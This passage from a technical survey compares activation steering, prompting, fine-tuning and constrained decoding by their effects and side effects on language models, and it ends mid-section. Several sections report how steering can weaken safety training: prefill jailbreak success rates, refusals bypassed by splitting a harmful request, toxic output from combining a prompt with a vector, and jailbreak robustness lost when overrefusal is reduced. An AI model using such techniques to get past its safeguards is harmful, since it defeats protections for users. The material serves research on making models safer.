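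Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, argue that light steering gives good value because the wanted behaviour grows in proportion to the strength, while helpfulness falls with its square. They score behaviour, $B$, as the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, and prove that

$$B(s) \geq \tanh\left(ks + \operatorname{arctanh} B(0)\right),$$

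where $k$ is a constant and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With $k = 0.5$ and a starting score of −0.5, this lower limit is −0.05 at strength 1, 0.42 at strength 2, 0.74 at strength 3 and 0.90 at strength 4. It rises almost in a straight line at first, then flattens as it nears 1.

Helpfulness, $P$, is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the behaviour. With constants $a$ and $c$, the second theorem gives an upper limit that holds with high probability:

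$$P(s) \leq \frac{P(0)}{P(0) + a\,(1 - P(0))\,(1 + c s^2)}.$$

Both theorems assume that the change in the model's last layer grows in proportion to $s$, which Wolf and colleagues found to be roughly true when $s$ is small. The first also assumes that this change favours every wanted answer over every unwanted one by at least a fixed margin. The second assumes that, on unrelated questions, the change raises the scores of some likely answers and lowers the scores of others at random.

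This randomness is why the loss grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. Suppose a correct answer has weight 2 and two wrong answers have weight 1 each, so the correct one has a probability of 50%. Steering multiplies the weight of one wrong answer by $e^s$ and divides the other's by $e^s$. For small $s$, the two changes almost cancel. The probability of the correct answer falls by 0.8 percentage points at $s = 0.25$, by 3.0 at $s = 0.5$ and by 10.7 at $s = 1$, so each doubling of the strength makes the loss nearly four times as large. Steering pushes all the wanted answers in the same direction, so its effects on the wanted behaviour don't cancel.

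As an invented example, suppose steering at strength $s$ produces a gain of $0.4s$ and a loss of $0.1s^2$, in units that a developer values equally. The net benefit peaks at 0.4 when $s = 2$ and falls to zero at $s = 4$, beyond which steering does more harm than good. A real developer would have to measure both curves.

The theorems give only a lower bound on behaviour and an upper bound on helpfulness, so a real model may not follow these curves. For a model that answers correctly 60% of the time, with $a = 0.25$, the upper bound on helpfulness without steering is 86%. Light steering could therefore leave helpfulness unchanged without contradicting the theorem.

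Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. At strength 2.5, the behaviour score had changed sign in every case, while accuracy on MMLU questions had fallen only moderately. Accuracy and performance on programming tasks both followed roughly quadratic curves. But fitting the behaviour curves gave values of $k$ between 0.5 and 3, while a separate estimate from the model's last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4, so the theory predicts the shape of the trade-off better than its size.

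The weakest assumption in this explanation is that side effects are random. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour often shifts specific other behaviours. If a vector for warmth consistently pushed the model toward agreeing with the user, it would lower the probability of correct answers to questions where the user is wrong. That loss would grow linearly with steering strength from the start, so even light steering would noticeably reduce quality.

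### Activations outside the familiar range

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute the loss to activations that the rest of the model never learned to process. They begin by writing fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as one equation. A linear layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, called the bias. Each method changes one or both:

$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + s\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + s\,\Delta b).$$

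Fine-tuning can change $W$ and $b$, LoRA normally changes only $W$, and a steering vector changes only $b$. A steering vector adds the same shift at every token, while the shift from a weight change, $\Delta W h$, depends on the token. The equation also includes a strength $s$ for fine-tuning, which a developer can adjust after training.

To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question, one with the wanted quality and one with its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, then

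$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{p_+}{p_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{p_+ + p_-}{1 - p_+ - p_-}.$$

Suppose steering changes the probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.01. Preference rises from 1.10 to 3.00, but utility falls from −0.41 to −1.32 because the model now gives more probability to other text. That text could be gibberish, but it could also be a third, equally good review, so this measure can exaggerate the damage.

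In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, all the methods produced similarly shaped curves. Preference rose almost linearly with steering strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction.

The explanation is that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region of the space of possible activations, and later layers have learned to interpret only that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. Xu and colleagues describe how well the later layers still work by a factor $D$ between 0 and 1:

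$$D(s) = \left(1 + \frac{(s - s_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the strength at which the line passes through the region, $L$ sets how far steering can go before $D$ falls noticeably, and $p$ sets how steeply it then falls. Utility depends on the strength only through $D$. Preference is a linear function of $s$ multiplied by $D$, plus a constant. With $s_0 = 0$, $L = 100$ and $p = 1$, $D$ is 0.99 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 10 and 0.2 at strength 20. If the linear function is $s$ and the constant is zero, preference is 0.99, 5 and 4 at these strengths, so too much steering can weaken even the behaviour it is meant to produce.

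The formulas fitted the measured curves closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases. But the formula for preference has nine adjustable constants, because $s_0$, $L$ and $p$ take different values for positive and negative strengths, so it could fit well even if the explanation behind it were wrong. For small strengths and $s_0 = 0$, the explanation also predicts a roughly quadratic loss, as Wolf and colleagues' theory does, so the shape of the curve isn't evidence for one over the other. Both mechanisms could contribute to the loss.

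If unfamiliar activations are the problem, training that takes quality into account should help. Xu and colleagues' method, SPLIT, trains the vector to keep both answers in each pair probable while widening the gap between them. The AxBench benchmark combines scores for the wanted concept, the user's instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 9B, a SPLIT vector scored 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the best other trained vector and 1.06 for the plain difference of means. On Qwen2.5 7B, SPLIT led the next best vector by only 0.01.

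### Steering only some tokens

A vector that suppresses toxic language has nothing to do in a recipe, yet basic steering adds it there too. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the steering at each token by a gate, $g(h)$, between 0 and 1. For an ordinary steering vector, their method (DSAS) gives

$$h' = h + g(h)\,s\,u, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + d).$$

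The gate is a small classifier, with weights $\theta$ and $d$, that estimates how much an activation resembles those from toxic text. The researchers trained one for each steered layer on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The gate value scales the steering, so a token with a value of 0.05 receives 5% of the full amount.

The methods were compared at the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. CAST, an earlier method, makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer each input.

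| Qwen2.5 7B | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| Difference of means | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 11.12 | 74.3% |

Adding DSAS reduced toxicity by a further 4.4 points, with about the same drop in MMLU score. On this model, CAST left slightly more toxicity than DSAS but did not lower the MMLU score. On two smaller models, adding DSAS also reduced toxicity, with a similar drop in MMLU score.

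In another demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a story about an old man and his two sons, the model with ordinary steering continued with programming terms, while the model with DSAS wrote a story. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the DSAS model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file". The gate kept steering from disrupting the unrelated text, but it did not make steering less disruptive where it applied.

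Gating therefore suits behaviour that a developer wants to suppress when it occurs. A lasting trait such as warmth should show in every answer, which leaves few tokens to exempt from steering.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

KL-then-steer, introduced by Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, prepares a model for steering before anyone deploys it. During training, the software adds a random steering vector $v$ to the activations, and the loss penalises any resulting change in the model's answers to ordinary questions:

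$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{v,\,x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_v(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the steered model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original, unsteered model. The steering vectors come from sentences about concepts such as crime or anger, and are applied at random strengths in both directions.

Steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, even though the model could have learned to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues suggest it still worked because jailbreaks look very different from the ordinary questions in the training data.

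They tested Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector for refusing harmful requests. In the attack shown in the table, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue it.

| Steering strength | Original: attacks that succeed | Original: MT-Bench | KL-then-steer: attacks that succeed | KL-then-steer: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.53 | 90% | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 | 88% | 6.43 |
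| 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 | 74% | 5.17 |

At strength 0.5, the extra training reduced the loss of conversation quality from 0.48 points to 0.20. The difference in attack rates at this strength was one request out of 50. At strength 0.75, the loss was still 1.46 points, compared with 1.86 for the original model. The training therefore helped most with moderate steering, which had little effect on these attacks.

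The researchers also steered the same trained model against sycophancy, here the habit of choosing whichever answer the user suggests. At the same steering strength, it chose the user's suggestion less often and the correct answer more often than the original model did. The training had not targeted sycophancy, so the model's improved tolerance of steering extended beyond the refusal vector.

The paper's headline result is a 44% reduction in jailbreaks from combining KL-then-steer with DPO and steering, but its table shows a reduction of about a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%. DPO alone reached 14.3%, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

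Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only the prompts that a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, classified as unsafe. It classified every MT-Bench request as safe, so the original model answered them all without steering. The overall trade-off was comparable to using KL-then-steer on every prompt. Steering selectively requires no retraining of the main model, but running a second model of similar size roughly doubles the memory needed.

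### Letting the effect depend on the context

*MetaSteer* replaces the fixed vector with trained low-rank changes to the attention weights. In the equation from *Why Steering Works*, it changes $W$ instead of $b$, which makes it a form of LoRA. One token's attention to another depends on a query computed from the first and a key computed from the second. Changing the weights that produce queries and keys therefore affects each pair of tokens differently.

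Each model had one adapter, trained with DPO on answers that did or did not express a requested concept. The model receives the concept along with the user's request, so the same adapter can also steer towards concepts that were not in the training data.

Across 150 concepts, the average shift that the adapter caused matched the steering vector for the same concept more closely for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes such as how an answer frames its argument. This suggests that a single vector works reasonably well for broad changes but poorly for changes like framing, which have to affect different parts of an answer differently.

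On AxBench, the adapter expressed the concepts more strongly and produced more fluent text than a written prompt, the reference method, on all six models tested. But the score for following the user's instruction fell on five of them, from 1.77 to 1.47 out of 2 on Gemma 2 2B. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA mostly changed little. The adapter could also weaken refusals when a harmful request was split into a harmless instruction and a risky concept.

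### Steering during training to prevent a trait

A developer may also know in advance that training data will teach an unwanted trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the direction for that trait in the model's activations. From the trait's name and description, the software generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, then takes the difference in activations between the two sets of responses. Anthropic mainly studied "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (inventing false information) in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

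Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning suppressed the trait but lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training answers require a value of 5 along the "evil" direction and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the missing 3. If the developer supplies that 3 with a steering vector, the weights don't need to change in this direction, and the model returns to 2 when the vector is removed. According to Anthropic, this limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

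Developers can also use the vectors to choose data before training. Anthropic used them to pick conversations likely to strengthen a trait, and models trained on these conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on a random selection. Some of the conversations had looked harmless to an AI judge. For example, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector.

Good MMLU scores don't rule out other side effects of preventative steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method for sycophancy and hallucination on the same two models and on Qwen2.5 14B, at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of strengths, and coherence didn't fall, but the method only partly prevented the traits. Without steering, training on the trait data produced trait scores of 89% to 100%.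 At strength 3, sycophancy scores were 28% to 76% and hallucination scores were 70% to 95%.

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it lowered the share of successful attacks from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may have prevented much of that damage.

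With the sycophancy vector, the direction of the change depended on the model and the test. On Llama, successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench rate was the same at strength 3 as without steering, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The falls of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are too large and too consistent across the three models to be due to chance.

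## Activation steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared activation steering with two more familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning. It used lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested whether each method could get a model to work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. The trained methods learned each concept from at most 144 example answers, half of which expressed it.

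A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with any zero gets 0. Expressing the concept strongly therefore can't make up for ignoring the instruction.

Prompting scored highest at steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B, followed by fine-tuning. Among activation steering methods, only ReFT-r1, which trains a steering vector, came close. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, did worse than a simple difference of mean activations.

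Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) argue that this result understated how well autoencoders can steer, partly because the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The features then scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. But they had first discarded features that another measure predicted would steer poorly, then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result therefore applies to concepts that autoencoders represent well, which may not include the concept a user wants.

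### Counting more side effects

AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. SteerScope, a test suite by Yang and colleagues, adds nine more measures, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, successful jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests. Another four metrics, for a total of 15, measure concept expression, transfer to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how sensitive it is to the choice of examples.

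Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models: 19 forms of activation steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full SFT. They ran the tests that needed less compute on 500 concepts, those that needed more on 50, and SFT on only 20.

To combine the eleven side effects, let $x_j(0)$ be the score on test $j$ without steering, $x_j(s)$ the score at strength $s$, and $R_j$ the length of the test's scale. The composite side effect is

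$$D(s) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(s)}{R_j},$$

with the sign reversed for tests where a low score is good. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, it adds 0.2 to the sum, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 70% to 65% adds 0.05.

On both models, every steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt also had greater composite side effects. The strongest method, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the 2B model and by 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It adds a learned vector at every layer and uses a gate to adjust the amount for each token. A-PSR has a higher overall score than the written prompt on AxBench, so that narrower benchmark would have ranked it first. A-PSR also learns from the same prompts it is compared with, so someone must still be able to describe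 the concept in words.

The finding puts the written prompt on the trade-off frontier, but it doesn't make prompting the best choice at every level of control. The finding also depends somewhat on which side effects matter. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of cases for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. Those figures fell to 89% and 92% when the weights were concentrated on a few side effects. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

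### Other languages, and what steering still offers

The next test used the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and kept each method's strength fixed. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on 50 concepts (15 for SFT). DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a separate prompt for each concept. The fixed prompt is one sentence that tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. Gains and losses are on the two-point scales. The last column shows the share of the English improvement in overall score that remained in the other languages.

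| Gemma 2 9B | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 94% |
| SFT | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 83% |
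| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

Most methods still expressed the concept in other languages, but their answers followed the instruction less closely. The weaker methods lost more of their improvement on the smaller model, where the written prompt kept all of its improvement, A-PSR and LoRA each kept 92%, and the difference of means kept 46%.

LoRA did worse than the written prompt on the 9B model, with a smaller concept gain and a larger loss of relevance. On the 2B model it expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt (1.08 against 0.96) but lost more relevance (0.30 against 0.11). Yang and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration per model, so better settings might narrow the gap.

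According to Yang and colleagues, steering remains useful because its strength is adjustable and it can produce stronger effects. On the 2B model, A-PSR gained 1.31 points, more than either prompt. On the 9B model, the fixed prompt had a slightly stronger effect than A-PSR, so strong effects don't always require steering. But the fixed prompt lost more than twice as much relevance as A-PSR, and a developer can't adjust a prompt's strength by a set amount.

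Steering also needs training data. With 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the 9B model's overall score by 0.91, and LoRA raised it by 0.09. The written prompt, which needs no examples, raised it by 1.06. On the same model, two recent steering methods, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, improved the score no more than a control vector made from randomly relabelled examples. Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which may not have suited each method.

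### Concepts that are easy to ask for

Both benchmarks take their concepts from short written descriptions, which favours prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison may be unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. For users, this is a legitimate advantage, but it means the results are weak evidence about how the methods compare on behaviour that is easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as one writer's prose rhythm.

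The benchmarks also use single instructions. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, contrary examples earlier in a conversation often overrode an instruction. A steering vector acts at every token, so it might work better than an instruction in long conversations, but neither benchmark tests this.

The way answers are judged also limits the results. SteerScope's judge, GPT-4o-mini, is given at most 128 tokens and rates relevance by topic alone, not by how informative an answer is, so a useless answer can get full marks for relevance. In AxBench's check against five human raters, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another (0.57). This is good enough to detect large differences over hundreds of concepts, but not to rank methods with similar scores. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to both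 prompts and vectors.

### Steering a model while it reasons

MMLU normally requires only short answers, so it can miss damage to a model's writing. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning before answering 171 MMLU questions. They tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. They steered with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks sparse autoencoder features and their strengths from a description of the behaviour. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

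| | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Simple prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Simple prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

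Auto Steer lowered the 8B model's accuracy by about 18 points and the 70B model's by about 12. Some behaviours reduced accuracy far more than others. Steering the 8B model to be funny lowered its accuracy to 32.2%, and steering it to be educational lowered it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so part of the loss comes from responses that didn't finish in the right format.

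The accuracy column overstates prompting's advantage, because the two methods didn't achieve the same amount of control. On the 70B model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so it preserved accuracy partly by changing very little. Some behaviours also had little room to increase, such as professionalism, which already scored 4.9 in unsteered answers to exam questions. The study tested only the steering strengths that Auto Steer chose, and a lower strength might have given a better trade-off.

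On the 8B model, adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved all three scores compared with Auto Steer alone. On the 70B model, it improved coherence and accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

### Combining a prompt with moderate steering

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) gives better evidence for combining the two methods, because it varied the steering strength. The study steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity.

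For small models, steering vectors generally gave more control than prompts. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. The vector alone gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompts were about as effective as vectors. Prompts had a negligible effect on text quality at any model size.

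Beyond strength 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with the steering. Larger models withstood strong steering better. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering readability, presumably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing the facts in it.

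Combining a vector with a matching prompt gave the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best trade-off between control and text quality. In Gemma 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at strength 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. The benefit depends on lowering the strength. In one of the Qwen models, the combination damaged summaries more than the vector alone did at the same strength, especially above 1.

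The combination can also get past safety training. In Llama 3B, it produced clearly toxic summaries at moderate steering strengths, which neither method did alone. Braun and colleagues tried leaving out the vector at tokens whose activations were already beyond the average for the wanted behaviour, which reduced the damage but also weakened control.

Most of these results come from automatic measures, including perplexity, repetition and word overlap with a reference summary. These measures detect repetition well but can miss a single invented fact in an otherwise good summary, so the safe range of steering strengths may be narrower than it appears.

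### Damage close to the target

A steered model can keep its general knowledge and still lose a behaviour closely related to the one being changed. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied this with overrefusal, a safety-trained model's habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. One example is a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

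- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact.
- Control specificity means that related behaviour stays intact, here the refusal of requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual inputs, here jailbreaks.

They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in versions designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. One method, partial orthogonalisation, computes two directions. The false-refusal direction $f$ runs from the average activation on ordinary harmless requests to the average on harmless ones that sound dangerous. The true-refusal direction $t$ runs from the same starting point to the average on harmful requests. The method removes from $f$ whatever it shares with $t$, then removes the resulting direction $v$ from each activation $h$:

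$$v = f - \frac{f \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t, \qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

If $f = (3,1)$ and $t = (0,2)$, then $v = (3,0)$. An activation of $(4,5)$ becomes $(0,5)$, and its component along the true-refusal direction stays the same.

The table shows each model before and after this treatment. In the last two columns, Llama Guard 2 judged how safe the answers were.

| Before → after, % | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe answers, harmful requests | Safe answers, jailbreaks |
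|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The models mostly kept their general abilities under all the methods, although one trained vector lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. They also mostly kept refusing plainly harmful requests, where the largest drop was 10 points. But safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. This was the most consistent side effect, and a developer who ran only the first two kinds of test would have missed it.

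Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on plots of the models' activations. Harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak lie close to harmless ones in these plots, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would affect both. The plots reduce the activations to two dimensions, so they support this explanation without proving it. The researchers chose the steering strengths using undisguised requests, and tuning on jailbreaks might help against known attacks. They didn't test prompting or fine-tuning, and a prompt telling the model to refuse less might do similar damage.

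Other evidence suggests that broad scores can miss such side effects. In SteerScope, a method's rank for refusing harmless requests had little or negative correlation with its rank on most other side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores concealed this.

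### Why some inputs respond in reverse

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

A vector with no real effect would shift about half the answers in each direction by chance. A share of 50% therefore suggests that the vector does not capture the behaviour, not that it represents the opposite. The count also includes shifts too small to change which answer the model gives.

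How reliable a vector will be depends partly on whether the differences between paired training examples point the same way. If two pairs give the differences $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, their average, $(3,0)$, is close to both. If they give $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, the average is $(1,0)$, which is far from either. An average can also be wrong for a minority of inputs. If three inputs need shifts of 3, 3 and −1 along some direction, the average shift is positive and pushes the third input the wrong way.

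The other property is how well the vector's direction separates examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. If the two groups have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ along this direction, their separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}.$$

If the means are 1 and −1, $d'$ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and it is 1 when both are 2. In the second case the groups overlap heavily, and no single shift suits most of the inputs.

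Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that a single fixed shift is too simple for some behaviours, however carefully a developer chooses the examples. The evidence comes from multiple-choice answers by one 2023 model. Still, a developer can calculate both properties from the training examples before generating any steered text, and use them to decide whether a behaviour suits a steering vector.

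## Restricting or selecting outputs during generation

Developers can also control a model's output without changing its weights or activations. Software can block tokens that would break a required format, or have the model write several answers and return the best one.

### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding checks these tokens against a formal description of the allowed outputs, such as a grammar or a JSON schema, which lists the fields an output must have and the type of value in each. If no valid output could follow from a token, the software sets its probability to zero (masking), then rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a field must contain a number, and the model gives "3" a probability of 30%, "4" 20% and "unknown" 50%. After masking, "3" has 60% and "4" has 40%. In general,

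$$p_{\text{mask}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; m_t}{Z_t},$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Masking guarantees a valid output if the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, but it can change how likely each valid output is. Suppose a model's first token is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A valid ending follows A only 1% of the time, but always follows B. Without masking, the model produces a valid output starting with A 0.9% of the time and one starting with B 10% of the time, so about 92% of its valid outputs start with B. Masking allows both first tokens because either can lead to a valid output. The model therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and masking then forces a valid ending that the model would rarely have written.

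In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because every output that started with 0 had to continue as 00000.

### Correcting the distortion

To reproduce the model's own preferences among valid outputs, the software must weight each token by $c$, the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid output:

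$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{\leq t}).$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, which gives weights of 0.009 and 0.1. Masking in effect treats both values of $c$ as 1. Computing $c$ exactly is impractical for a real model, because it depends on every possible continuation.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates $c$ from earlier samples. It starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes. After one output starting with A, it has recorded that 99% of the probability after A led to invalid endings, so it lowers its estimate for A to 0.01. The next output then starts with B about 92% of the time.

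Real tasks have far more branches, so learning takes much longer. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral 7B, and on some problems the distribution barely improved. ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples on one programming problem where masking produced 12, but 69 on another where masking produced 363. ASAp follows the model's distribution more closely, which helps only when that distribution favors correct answers. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems.

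A simpler method, rejection sampling, generates complete outputs and discards the invalid ones, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains. It exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs. In the A and B example it would need about nine attempts on average, but with a strict grammar and long outputs it might almost never succeed. Researchers are still looking for corrections that need less computation, and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes one.

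### The dispute over format and reasoning

Format rules may also make a model reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) tested five models on mathematics and puzzles. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the fields. But 60% of its JSON answers on this test had parsing errors, so much of the drop probably came from broken syntax, which masking would have prevented.

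Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a provider setting that makes the model return JSON. JSON mode did badly on Last Letter, a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response, so it answered without first working the problem out. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

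In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON prompts were different. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a better prompt, and with it Llama 3 8B scored 73% on Last Letter without masking and 77% with masking.

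The test is weak evidence that masking improves reasoning. The company has a commercial interest in the result, the difference is only six answers out of 150, and the mask ruled out some mistakes by requiring a four-letter answer. The test does show that a format need not do harm when the prompt explains it.

### Constraining only the answer

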